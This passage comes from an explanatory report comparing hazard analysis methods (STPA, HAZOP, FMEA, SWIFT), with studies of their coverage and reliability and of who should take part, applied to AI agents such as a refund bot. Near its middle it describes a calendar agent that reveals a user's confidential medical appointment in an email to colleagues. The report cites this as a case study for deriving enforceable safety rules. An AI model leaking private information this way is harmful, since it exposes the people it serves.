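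This is an impressive result, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The HAZOP had already missed the fire when the comparison began, so STPA could only match or beat it on that measure. A fair test would also include plants where a HAZOP caught a fault before it caused an accident, to see whether an STPA team would catch it too. Leveson's account also doesn't give how many findings STPA produced or how many of the 436 actions they matched.

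Heikkilä and colleagues at VTT, a Finnish research institute, had no such accident to check against. They studied a design for driverless carriers that move shipping containers on roads shared with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers did the STPA and two did the HAZOP, and both analyses took about the same time. The teams exchanged some ideas when they agreed on the system's boundaries beforehand. Both methods were good at finding commands that came late or in the wrong order. The researchers thought STPA was better at finding hazards that arise when a system works as designed, and at checking whether a machine had carried out a command. They judged the methods by experience and published no counts.

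They also found STPA harder to learn. In a HAZOP, only the facilitator needs to know the method well, because "deviation" is an easy idea to explain. In an STPA, everyone has to understand its special terms and the basics of feedback control. This matters for an organisation with no hazard analysts on staff. However, only one of the three STPA researchers had used the method before, and their inexperience may also have held back STPA's results. Leveson complains that in published comparisons generally, experts often run the HAZOP while beginners run the STPA.

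In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, an earlier VTT review for the nuclear industry, Teikari (2014) reaches a similar view of the training required. Teikari rates the expertise needed for STPA as high and for HAZOP as medium, but thinks one person can do an STPA, whereas a HAZOP needs at least four. Teikari also expects STPA to find everything HAZOP finds and more, but only "theoretically", and notes that STPA had rarely been applied without Leveson or her students.

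### Comparisons with fault trees and FMEA

There is more evidence on how STPA compares with FMEA and fault trees. A fault tree works backwards from an accident through the combinations of events that could cause it. Both methods focus on failures more than HAZOP does, so outperforming them is weak evidence that STPA would outperform HAZOP.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Their task was to list safety requirements for the software. The students had little experience of safety analysis and received two hours of training in each method.

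| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements listed | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements. It might have produced even more if the groups had been given more than two hours for each task. The students rated the three methods as about equally easy to use, which is encouraging for non-specialists.

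Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", but the total includes only what the students found, so the row does not show how much they all missed. The three averages also add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers combined the lists without removing duplicates. If so, the figures show that STPA gave the longest list, but not that its list contained the other two. The second row may favour STPA, because the researchers took part of their classification of requirements from a book by Leveson. The experiment was also small: three groups each used three methods, producing only nine lists.

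A less favourable study, *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025), applied STPA to a backup system that pumps water into the spent fuel pool at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. The plant's existing risk model included 40 ways the system's 27 components could fail and four operator errors. STPA could identify all 40 failures and described errors like those four in more detail, but Koivisto concluded that it offered little benefit for the extra time. Nuclear experts found the control diagram the most useful part because it combined many documents in one picture that people from different fields could discuss.

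This system was a poor test of STPA's advantages because it is simple and has no automated control, while an AI deployment has a great deal. But Koivisto's observation about counting applies more widely. The number of scenarios in an STPA depends heavily on how willing the analyst is to merge similar causes, so a longer list may just divide the same causes more finely.

### The claim to find everything

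The Handbook makes a much stronger claim than any of these studies. It says that in every evaluation against older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found all the causal scenarios those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Heikkilä and colleagues object that the Handbook gives no direct references for this claim. A footnote directs readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

Some evidence supports the claim. Koivisto's results fit the part about finding everything, and Teikari describes a study of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, co-written by Leveson, in which STPA found every cause in the existing fault trees and others, such as delayed commands and feedback. Teikari also cites a comparison by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, in which only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts didn't know about. That result comes from an introduction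 to STPA that Leveson co-wrote. A student who reanalysed the shutdown system of Canada's Darlington nuclear plant found more hazards than an earlier FMEA had, but none of the additional hazards was particularly significant.

Many of the comparisons also redo an existing analysis with STPA. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Ladkin, 2014) discusses one in which Leveson's group reworked the aircraft-brake example from an aerospace safety guideline. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld University, agrees that the traditional methods miss too much and accepts reworking as a standard way to compare methods. But he notes a common reply, that any doctoral student can improve a technique until it does better on a chosen example. He also describes the same thing happening to STPA when Daniel Jackson analysed an example from Leveson's own book with the formal modelling language Alloy and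 found problems that STPA had missed. One of Ladkin's colleagues then began another analysis and found problems that Jackson seemed to have missed.

If the latest analyst usually finds something new, a longer list from the second method is weak evidence that the method is better. The tendency to find something new also counts against the claim that STPA finds everything. Researchers could test that claim better by comparing an analysis with the accidents and near misses that occur over a system's lifetime. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) recognises this option but notes that researchers often compare methods with each other instead.

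Practitioners are more cautious about STPA than the Handbook is. Stefanakos and colleagues write that many regard STPA as covering all the causes that classical methods find, yet they used SHARD alongside it for their mammography robot. Leveson has also softened her position, writing in 2026 that STPA has proved cheaper than other standard techniques in other industries but that cost comparisons with HAZOP are still needed. The evidence so far justifies using STPA to look for hazards that a HAZOP may miss, but not dropping HAZOP on the assumption that STPA would find everything HAZOP does.

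### STPA on AI products

AI companies have shown some interest in both STPA and FMEA. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners about adapting the two methods to machine learning, and concluded that both methods could usefully structure assessments of social and ethical risks.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then tried both methods on a product that generates images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated text-to-image models. They examined three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters, and a film-maker's use of the finished product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage.

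STPA identified 22, 16 and 9 unsafe commands at the three stages, and FMEA identified 22, 14 and 11 failure modes, for a total of 47 each. Both analyses found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, and so leave the model unable to draw what those words describe.

STPA also found problems between teams. In one, the responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements to the product team too late to use. In another, the product team never sees the results from the filter on finished images. A HAZOP team could have found the first by applying the guideword LATE to the requirements, but only if its description of the system included both teams. The same person led both analyses, so ideas may have carried over between them. Rismani and colleagues present the work as an illustration and had no later failures to check it against.

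An earlier comparison of FMEA and STPA suggests that people who know one product or process well can do an FMEA, while an STPA needs people with a view of the whole system. It also recommends starting the STPA earlier, because relations between teams and components are harder to change than the components themselves. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) builds on this comparison to develop PHASE, a hazard analysis process for AI. The paper favours STPA's approach, partly because practitioners liked starting from harms.

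More recent research applies STPA to language models that act through tools. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses it to examine software that does hazard analysis with a language model. The hazards it finds include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with known errors still in it. Both arise in the system around the model, so testing the model's answers would not reveal them.

The closest published case to the hospital's assistant is a calendar agent that resolves clashes between meetings. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

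Doshi and colleagues identify what each affected person values, define losses in terms of those values, and derive requirements from the losses. They then rewrite the requirements as rules that separate software can enforce before each action. One rule blocks any email containing information that should be kept private from its recipient. Another requires the agent to email every participant immediately after it changes an event. In a formal model of the agent, the rules prevented leaks of private data that were possible without them. This is a stronger guarantee than having a second language model check the emails, but it depends on correct labels for what is private, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

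Their version of STPA keeps the losses but leaves out the control diagram and the four questions. The omission matters for the second rule, which ensures that the agent sends the email but not that the participant reads it before leaving for a meeting that has moved. A control diagram would show this gap as an arrow going to the participant with none coming back.

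## How many hazards a HAZOP finds

Leveson and Thomas say that their four questions cover every type of unsafe command, and ASEMS Online makes a similar claim for HAZOP's guidewords. Both claims are about the prompts, but an organisation about to launch a product needs to know how many of the product's hazards the people in the meeting will find. A few researchers have tried to measure this, nearly all of them in industrial plants or defence projects. Their figures range from a third to 95%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted.

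### A full grid and an incomplete list

Once a team has chosen a node and an attribute, the guidewords cover every possible deviation from the design intent, because OTHER THAN includes whatever the more specific words leave out. The team may still miss some of those deviations.

Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. They write that HAZOP considers a very complete set of deviations, but that a team may still miss a cause or consequence of a deviation it has discussed. They also think the catch-all guidewords are hard to apply thoroughly. For example, when the refund agent retrieves a customer's records, the deviation OTHER THAN content could mean last year's policy, another customer's order, a blank page or the policy for a different country. A team that writes only "another customer's order" in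 the cell may move on without considering the other three, and a reviewer who checks only for empty cells won't notice the omission.

To find a hazard, the team has to draw a node in the right place, choose the right attribute, think of the specific deviation, see how it could happen, and recognise the harm. If a team had a 90% chance of success at each of these five steps, it would find only 59% of the hazards (0.9⁵). The 90% is invented, but it illustrates how a careful team can fill the whole grid and still miss many hazards. The same accident often comes up at more than one node, which gives the team another chance to find it. A second independent chance would raise the total to 83%, but in practice it adds less because the same people have the same gaps in their knowledge both times.

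A study can also find a hazard but miss some of its causes or effects. Wu and Lind (2017) point out in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* that a team can never be sure it has considered them all. For example, two teams might both write that a distressed customer never reaches a person, while only one discovers that nobody staffs the queue at weekends. A researcher would have to count causes, not just hazards, for their scores to differ.

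### Reliability, coverage and validity

In the 1980s people often criticised safety analyses as incomplete, but *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) objected that this criticism rested on little scientific evaluation. It proposed three measures. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) gives formulas for them, which amount to the following.

| Measure | Formula | Standard of comparison |
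|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards that one team found ÷ all hazards that the parallel teams found | Other people using the same method |
| Coverage | Hazards that the method found ÷ all known hazards of the kinds it looks for | Other methods |
| Validity | Accident contributors that the method identified ÷ all contributors in accident reports | Real accidents |

A study can score well on one measure and badly on another. If two teams examine the refund agent and list the same 30 hazards, each has a reliability of 100%, even if both missed another 30. If the method isn't designed to look for mass fraud, a study can miss the sentence that a thousand customers copy from the internet without losing coverage, though the omission reduces its validity once the fraud has happened.

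Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis by having analysts study the same object independently, and by comparing the results with those of other methods and with actual accidents. According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP's coverage was 89% and its validity 71%, and the analysts agreed completely on the hazards in only one of three studies. Reliability fell as low as 50% when the comparison also included the events that could lead to an accident and the permanent conditions that made one more likely.

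The gap between 89% and 71% suggests that HAZOP found most of what it is designed to find, but that some real accidents had other contributors. The drop in agreement may matter more in practice. Analysts can easily agree that a plant might catch fire, but they agreed less about the events that lead to the fire, and a safeguard usually has to act on those events. Experience didn't guarantee a better result. Caseley and colleagues mention a case in which the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

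Suokas attributed many of the omissions to both methods' use of a "heuristic rather than an algorithmic" search. The guidewords help people look but don't determine what they find. These experiments were few and are about forty years old. Caseley and colleagues knew of no later published use of the measures in industry.

In a companion experiment, *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction with hazard and operability study*, Suokas and Karvonen (1985) compared manual HAZOPs of two industrial systems with fault trees built by software. The software missed some of the hazardous deviations, mainly because its models of the components were incomplete. But it identified some of the causes more accurately than the HAZOP teams did.

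### Checking the methods against incidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988) tested validity again, with a larger set of cases, in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They then judged which contributors to these events each of four methods would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant: HAZOP; FMEA; action error analysis, which examines operators' mistakes; and the management oversight and risk tree (MORT), which looks for management failures.

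| Where the contributor arose | Validity |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 |
| People | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| All contributors | 0.55 |

These figures pool the four methods, so none of them measures HAZOP alone. Since MORT is designed to find management failures, HAZOP by itself might have scored below 0.33 on those failures. The figures also depend on judgements about analyses that nobody carried out. Someone who knows how an accident happened can easily believe that a team would have foreseen it, which would make the figures too high. On the other hand, plants have incidents partly because their existing precautions failed, so a collection of incidents may contain unusually many hazards that are hard to foresee.

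The case for using guidewords in AI depends largely on the hazards they find outside the model, so the low score for management and information weakens it. The refund agent's outdated policy, late delivery records and unstaffed weekend queue are all failures of information or organisation. If half the contributors to a deployment's accidents involved people and the other half involved management and information, the rates in the table would give a validity of 0.41.

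That calculation is crude, since a language model is neither plant equipment nor a member of staff. An AI team can also treat an approval step or a staff rota as a node, and may then do better than an analyst who mainly studies pipes, though no published study has shown this.

Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management and information mainly in general terms. For the refund agent, a general entry might be "staff may be unavailable". The retailer needs a specific entry, such as "nobody answers the queue from Friday evening to Monday", to know what to change. The hardest contributors to identify included maintenance errors, design errors and operators who misjudged the state of the process. An employee who trusts a faulty summary from the refund agent makes a similar misjudgement. Suokas and Pyy recommended studying important human activities more closely and systematically collecting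 experience once a plant is running.

### Estimating what nobody found

A hazard that no team, method or accident has revealed can't appear in any of these three measures. Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, tag them and release them, then make a second catch and count the tags. If tagged fish are as easy to catch as the rest, the share of tagged fish in the second catch should match their share in the whole lake. Let n₁ be the number tagged, n₂ the size of the second catch, m the number of tagged fish in it, and N the unknown total:

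m / n₂ = n₁ / N

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Caseley and colleagues estimate the total number of hazards using capture-recapture, a method for estimating fish populations. They treat one team's list as the tagged fish and another team's as the second catch. If one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 30, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 15 = 40. Together the teams have found 35 different hazards, so about five remain unfound. By the same estimate, the first team found 50% of the hazards and the second found 75%.

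They applied this to a Ministry of Defence project in which two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a mobile land platform. Both contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard and spent almost the same time on three tasks related to hazard identification (344 and 350 hours). A safety auditor compared their lists of hazards midway through the assessment. A second auditor, who had not seen the first's results, compared the lists again at the end.

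| | Midway | Midway, without features that the project later dropped | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 84 | 68 | 47 |
| Estimated share found by contractors 1 and 2 | 55% and 48% | 67% and 49% | 85% and 88% |

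The first column gives 46 × 40 / 22 = 83.6, which implies about 20 hazards on neither list. The last gives 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9, which implies about one. The fall from 84 to 47 overstates the improvement because some of the early hazards belonged to optional features that the project abandoned, so 68 is the fairer starting point. Both contractors used checklists and their experience of similar projects alongside HAZOP, so the results don't show what the guidewords contributed.

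The estimates depend heavily on which entries the auditor counts as matches. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "High audible noise level" clearly match. It is harder to judge whether one contractor's "human error" matches the other's stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. If the first auditor had accepted five more matches, the midway estimate would have fallen from 84 to 68 with no change in either contractor's work. Since a different auditor made the later comparison, some of the apparent progress may come from more generous matching.

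Two studies that find the same hazard may still rate its severity differently. The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards at the end. Two hazards were rated negligible by one contractor and catastrophic by the other. Most of the larger differences had reasonable explanations, such as one design using more toxic materials.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a deployment has 120 hazards. Forty are so obvious that every team finds them, while each team has a one-in-four chance of finding any of the other 80. Each team lists 60 hazards, the 40 obvious ones and 20 obscure ones. The two lists have 45 hazards in common, the 40 obvious ones and a quarter of the 20 obscure ones. The estimated total is therefore 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. The teams have found 75 different hazards and would conclude that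 about five remain, when the real number is 45.

Obvious hazards increase the overlap between teams' findings, which makes the search look nearly complete. This is especially likely when teams share training and checklists, because they tend to find the same hazards easy to spot. The final estimate of 47 for the defence project is therefore best read as a minimum.

The guideword study of Guiochet's walking frame found 16 hazards, including all six from the workshop. The formula therefore gives a total of 6 × 16 / 6 = 16, which would mean that the guideword study missed nothing. But the workshop may have found the six hazards that were easiest to find, in which case we can learn almost nothing about the rest from the calculation.

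The estimated total can also be too high. If one team consists of security engineers and the other of customer service staff, each may do thorough work but find different hazards, and the small overlap would inflate the estimate. The two teams should therefore look for the same range of hazards and, as far as possible, work without knowing each other's results.

### Two teams, one plant

The most favourable figures come from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, which had different but equally expert teams conduct HAZOPs of the same unit at several sites. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. By a capture-recapture estimate, each team therefore found about 95% of all the major scenarios. If their omissions were independent, the two teams together would miss one major scenario in 400.

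The consultancy sells HAZOPs, and it doesn't give the number of sites or scenarios behind these results. It also sets strict conditions for achieving them, including an expert team, a fully competent leader, reasonably current drawings and separate study of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It reports that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited neglect those non-routine operations. The 95% figure is therefore a fair guide to what a HAZOP can achieve for major accidents under good conditions, but few ordinary studies meet those conditions.

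*PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019) compared ordinary HAZOPs from several sites that ran the same process, for each of two processes. Hazards that only one site recognised were as common as hazards that every site recognised.

This gives an estimate of how likely a site is to recognise a hazard. If three sites each have the same chance p of recognising any hazard, the chance that exactly one does so is 3p(1 − p)², and the chance that all three do is p³. These are equal when p is about 63%. The number of sites makes little difference, since the figure is 67% for two and 60% for five. The estimate is rough, because real hazards differ in difficulty and supposedly identical plants differ in detail, but it is still much closer to Suokas's lower results than to 95%. Schmidt and Herbig conclude that a HAZOP is not objective, and that its value lies in disciplining the team and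 documenting its judgements.

### Where "only half" comes from

Some of the process-safety literature gives a lower figure. In *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) write that in various studies "figures of only half of the important scenarios identified are common". They mention studies that checked after an incident whether anyone had predicted it, but they cite no source for the figure. Their related papers point to two likely origins, neither of which measured the share of important scenarios that HAZOP teams find.

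Park, Bansod and colleagues (2017), in *A New Semi-Automated HAZID Method for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios*, cite a review by Kaszniak of 46 US Chemical Safety Board investigations, 21 of which were directly associated with hazard analysis. In nine of the 21 cases, nobody had done an analysis. In the other 12 (57%), there was an analysis, but eight did not account for earlier lessons and four missed a credible scenario.

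That figure is a share of accidents, and it can't be converted to a share of scenarios without knowing how many scenarios the teams identified correctly. A board that investigates serious accidents has little reason to count those. The figure also depends heavily on which incidents are included. *Ensuring HAZOP Quality* cites data from the US offshore regulator in which hazard identification contributed to only 13% of 1,443 incidents. This is also a share of incidents, so it doesn't mean that HAZOP finds 87% of hazards.

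The other likely origin is *Results Matter* (MacGregor, 2016), which compares three real HAZOPs from the oil and gas industry with a rival method that MacGregor helped to introduce. Analysts using the rival method follow the flow through the plant and consider how each component could fail. The HAZOPs listed 822 causes, 49% of the 1,682 found with the rival method. Park, Bansod and colleagues describe this as more than a doubling of the number of scenarios, but MacGregor counted causes, and one scenario can have many causes.

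The ratio of two lists' lengths does not measure coverage either. For the largest of the three facilities, a unit that breaks heavy oil down into lighter products, the HAZOP listed 688 causes and the rival method listed 1,470. MacGregor found that 1,024 of the 1,470 had no equivalent in the HAZOP. The HAZOP had therefore found about 30% of the rival method's causes, although its list was 47% as long. It also listed 95 causes that the rival method had missed. The rival method produced only about a third more recommendations, despite listing more than twice as many causes.

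At the two smaller facilities, MacGregor listed the rival method's causes from the drawings without holding a full meeting. Operators or maintenance workers at the site would know about nearly all the causes that only the HAZOP teams found. An AI team that worked only from a software diagram could lack the same kind of knowledge.

A companion article, Park, Rogers and Pasman's *Is HAZOP a Reliable Tool?* (2018), cites both Kaszniak and MacGregor but not Suokas and Pyy, whose figure of 0.55 best fits the description of studies that look back from an incident. "Only half" is reasonable as a warning against complacency, but not as HAZOP's measured success rate.

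### Newer measurements, and one that an AI team could make

More recent research has mostly measured things that are easier to count than undiscovered hazards. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compares the safeguards listed in the worksheets of 16 HAZOPs with those in the plants' drawings, using similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia. The safeguards included control systems, alarms that need a human response, automatic safety functions and mechanical devices such as relief valves. Completeness varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and the consistency of the method, and it tended to improve when teams repeated a study.

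This check measures how well the team knows its existing safeguards, so a team could list every one and still miss a hazard that has no safeguard. It takes little effort, though, and would work for AI. The retailer could compare the safeguards in its worksheet with the spending limits, permissions, filters and alerts set up in its software. If the worksheet omits several of them, the team probably had an incomplete picture of the deployment. If it lists an alert that doesn't exist, the team has accepted a risk because it wrongly believed the alert was there.

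Software may also help find hazards that a manual HAZOP misses. In *Automated HAZOP revisited*, Taylor (2017) draws on more than 30 years of applying automated HAZOP, including several full-scale validation studies. Combining automated and manual HAZOP significantly improved quality and saved a limited amount of effort. That experience comes from process plants, where the software can use detailed knowledge of standard equipment, and an AI deployment has fewer standard parts.

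The field lacks a large comparison in which many teams study the same system and researchers pool the results. Pasman and Rogers (2016), in *How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse*, found no such exercise comparing computer-assisted HAZOPs with human teams, and called for one. They also wrote that the human and organisational side of accident scenarios needs much more study. None of the guideword studies of AI and robots described earlier measured reliability by having independent teams apply the same method to the same system. The experiment at the London anticoagulation clinic compared two lists, but they came from different methods, SWIFT and HFMEA.

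A retailer could make a small measurement of its own before launch by having two groups of three people, working separately, each spend two hours on the handover to staff. This would take 12 person-hours. If one group found 12 hazards and the other 10, with six in common, the estimated total would be 20. The groups would have found 16 between them, leaving at least four to find if the estimate had its usual downward bias. An overlap this small would be a good reason to have a second group study the refund command as well. A large overlap would be less informative, since both groups might have found only the obvious hazards.

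## Who should take part

A retailer that wants two groups to examine its refund agent will probably have to use its own staff, since few retailers employ anyone trained in hazard analysis. The usual term, "non-specialists", covers people with very different knowledge. A customer service employee may never have heard of a guideword but knows which customers give up and why. A manager from another department may know neither the method nor the work. A customer may also know neither, but suffers the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

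Most of the evidence concerns staff who know the work, and nearly all of it comes from hospitals. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment with students is almost the only evidence on people who know neither the method nor the work. No experts did the same tasks, so it isn't clear how far the students fell short.

### Who asks and who answers

*Human factors in the HAZOP process*, a 2024 information sheet from Western Australia's Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, calls for team members who are competent and experienced in their own disciplines. Like the HAZOP standards, it also calls for an experienced facilitator.

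An employee who has handled refunds for ten years meets the first of these requirements without any training in hazard analysis. The main conflict between the guidance and the use of non-specialists therefore concerns the facilitator, who has to understand both the method and the system, judge when to stay on a problem and when to move on, and notice when the team needs a break. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, holds the leader mainly responsible for the quality of the review, but adds that failings in the organisation can also spoil it.

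The department also wants the facilitator to be as impartial as possible and someone around whom people feel comfortable speaking up. At the retailer, this counts against the obvious candidate, the head of customer service, because an employee may hesitate to mention the unstaffed weekend queue to the manager who drew up the rota. The department also warns that people tend to trust an authority's opinion whatever its content, and that groups tend to agree for the sake of harmony.

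There are two claims to test: that untrained staff can answer a facilitator's questions well enough to reveal the hazards in their work, and that they can ask the questions themselves. The fullest experiment with newcomers tested only the first.

### Two workshops at a London clinic

The London service that Potts and colleagues studied treats patients on warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. Pharmacists run its clinics at more than 30 community sites. Patients usually come every six to eight weeks for a blood test, and the pharmacist then sets the dose and the date of the next visit.

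The researchers formed two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. None of the ten had used a hazard-analysis method before. On the same day, one group did the SWIFT and the other did the HFMEA. The same two experienced facilitators led both workshops and used the same diagram, which divided the clinic's work into seven steps, from obtaining the patient list to concluding the appointment.

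Two researchers then compared the lists. At first they agreed only moderately on what counted as a match, so they added a category for partial matches and settled their differences by discussion. For example, "Unaware of patient transport needs" in the SWIFT partly matched a broader HFMEA entry about patients' special requirements.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
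| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched in the other list | 17 (28%) | 16 (22%) |
| Partly matched | 11 (18%) | 14 (19%) |
| Not matched | 33 (54%) | 42 (58%) |
| Participants who said the workshop found hazards new to them | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Participants who said it changed their understanding of the risks | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other, even counting partial matches. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these fully matched a risk on the SWIFT list, and seven, including the risk that someone records the wrong dose, had no match at all.

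The overlap varied widely between steps. For the blood test, each group listed five risks, and nine of the ten entries had at least a partial match. For scheduling appointments, the SWIFT group listed five risks and the HFMEA group 13, with no full matches. People may agree more easily about a concrete measurement than about an administrative process that can go wrong in many ways. If so, two groups studying an AI agent's handover to staff should expect their lists to differ too.

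Potts and colleagues used a version of the capture-recapture formula, counting each partial match as half, and estimated that the service had 190 risks in total. By the same counting method, the two workshops together found about 110 different risks, or 58% of that total. The SWIFT alone found 32% and the HFMEA 38%. These shares may be too high, because both groups worked from the same diagram and would tend to miss whatever it left out.

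Other evidence from the clinic suggests that both groups missed hazards. Earlier investigations of incidents had identified communication with family doctors and other health services as a key problem, but the diagram covered only the clinic's own work, and both lists largely omitted the subject. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood. They also didn't mention that a patient's paper and electronic records might disagree. The pharmacists must have known about needles, so the diagram and the questions probably didn't prompt them to think about these hazards.

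The HFMEA group did bring up patients' understanding of their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. But the subject did not fit the structure of the analysis, so the group "parked" it and never returned to it. The final list included only one narrow entry on it, about making sure that the patient understands a new dose. The issue was largely lost even though the newcomers had the right knowledge and offered it. A facilitator can prevent this by listing subjects that don't fit and reviewing the list before the session ends. Potts and colleagues similarly advise teams to record issues that seem out of scope and review them regularly.

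The experiment supports using untrained staff as participants. In a few hours, people who had never done this kind of analysis listed many serious and realistic risks. But every group had an experienced facilitator asking the questions, so the experiment did not test whether untrained staff could manage without one.

The results also can't show which method is better. The HFMEA group had different people and three times as long, and either difference could explain the extra 11 risks. Potts and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SWIFT seems less effective, partly because, they say, its participants did not learn of new hazards. But in their table, all five SWIFT participants answered that they did. The text and table agree that SWIFT did less to change people's understanding of risk, but this finding rests on ten people. Nine of the ten also thought the process needed more time.

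### What experienced staff leave out

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked similar work against real incidents. Two teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust each did an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched three years of the trust's incident reports and found 22 within the scope of the analyses. The teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were missed doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration.

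Omitted doses, which would hardly surprise hospital staff, were the most commonly reported failure. A team can identify this failure by applying the guideword NO to giving a dose. This is a modest point in favour of guidewords, because an FMEA team has to think of how a step can fail. However, a team that examined only the prescription, and never made giving the drug a node, would miss the omission with either method.

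Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources of information besides their own experience. The Western Australian department similarly asks HAZOP teams to bring written records of past incidents because memory is unreliable. A retailer has no incidents from an agent it hasn't launched, but it probably has years of complaints about refunds that people handled. The team could read a sample of those complaints before the first meeting and check at the end whether its worksheet covers them.

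The hospital teams were also hard to assemble. The researchers invited 70 professionals, and 14 took part. They later asked the other 56 to comment on the results, but only three, all senior doctors, replied. One pointed out that the teams had missed important failures, such as failures in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. A single reader who had not attended the meetings could therefore improve the list, and any organisation could add such a review with little effort.

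Potts and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Shebl's team, two groups applied FMEA to the same process and mapped it in a similar way, but only a few risks appeared on both lists. The differences between the SWIFT and HFMEA lists in the London study may therefore be due as much to the two groups as to the two methods.

Lack of time can harm an analysis as much as lack of training. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 subjects for analysis and completed eight. Seven of the other 11 failed because participants didn't have time. Groups of radiotherapy staff in *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* finished, but with little time for discussion, they mainly listed common failures from routine practice. An AI team under the same pressure would probably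 list wrong answers and slow replies, which it would have tested for anyway.

### Does experience help?

The most experienced practitioner in one of Suokas's studies found the fewest hazards, but this is weak evidence against experience. It is a single case, and an expert's list may be shorter because it leaves out hazards that seem trivial or combines entries that a beginner would list separately.

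The evidence favours experience more for facilitators than for analysts. In the comparison of 16 Indonesian HAZOPs, the completeness of the safeguards column varied significantly with the facilitator's experience. The two findings are compatible because the jobs differ. Long familiarity with a type of system can make some hazards seem normal to an analyst who has to think of them, while practice probably helps a facilitator get other people to think of hazards.

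With a small budget, the retailer would do best to hire an experienced facilitator for two days and use its own staff for the other roles. If it can't afford a facilitator, SWIFT is a safer choice than HAZOP because leaders can usually learn it quickly. Even then, someone from outside the department should lead. The manager who knows neither the method nor the work could do this after some training, because that person has no rota to defend.

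### The people the system affects

Customers and patients know things that staff may not, such as whether it is obvious how to reach a person or what a confusing message made a patient do. At the London clinic, patient representatives sat on the board that oversees the service, but neither workshop included a patient. A patient might have objected when the HFMEA group set aside the subject of patient understanding.

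Some AI projects have included affected people in hazard analysis. Patient representatives helped Stefanakos and colleagues document the workflow for their mammography robot, and Rismani and colleagues held workshops with artists before analysing an image generator. In both cases, affected people contributed to the system description used in the analysis. This is a sensible role for them because they can point out errors in a description without knowing any guidewords. But neither team compared its results with those of an analysis done without affected people, so the number of hazards they added is unknown.

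The STAR study of red teaming offers a more direct comparison. Members of the groups that the attacks targeted were more sensitive than other raters to hate speech and stereotypes in the model's replies. This is evidence about who should judge whether a reply is harmful, which is a different task from anticipating the harm. But it suggests that a team without affected people may fill in the consequences column incorrectly, or decide that a deviation has no consequences worth recording.

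A customer is unlikely to sit through ten hours of guideword discussion. Before the study, the retailer could instead invite a few customers, including some who have had trouble getting a refund, to spend an hour reviewing the design intent. One of them might question whether 15 minutes is an acceptable wait for someone in danger.

### A language model instead of a team

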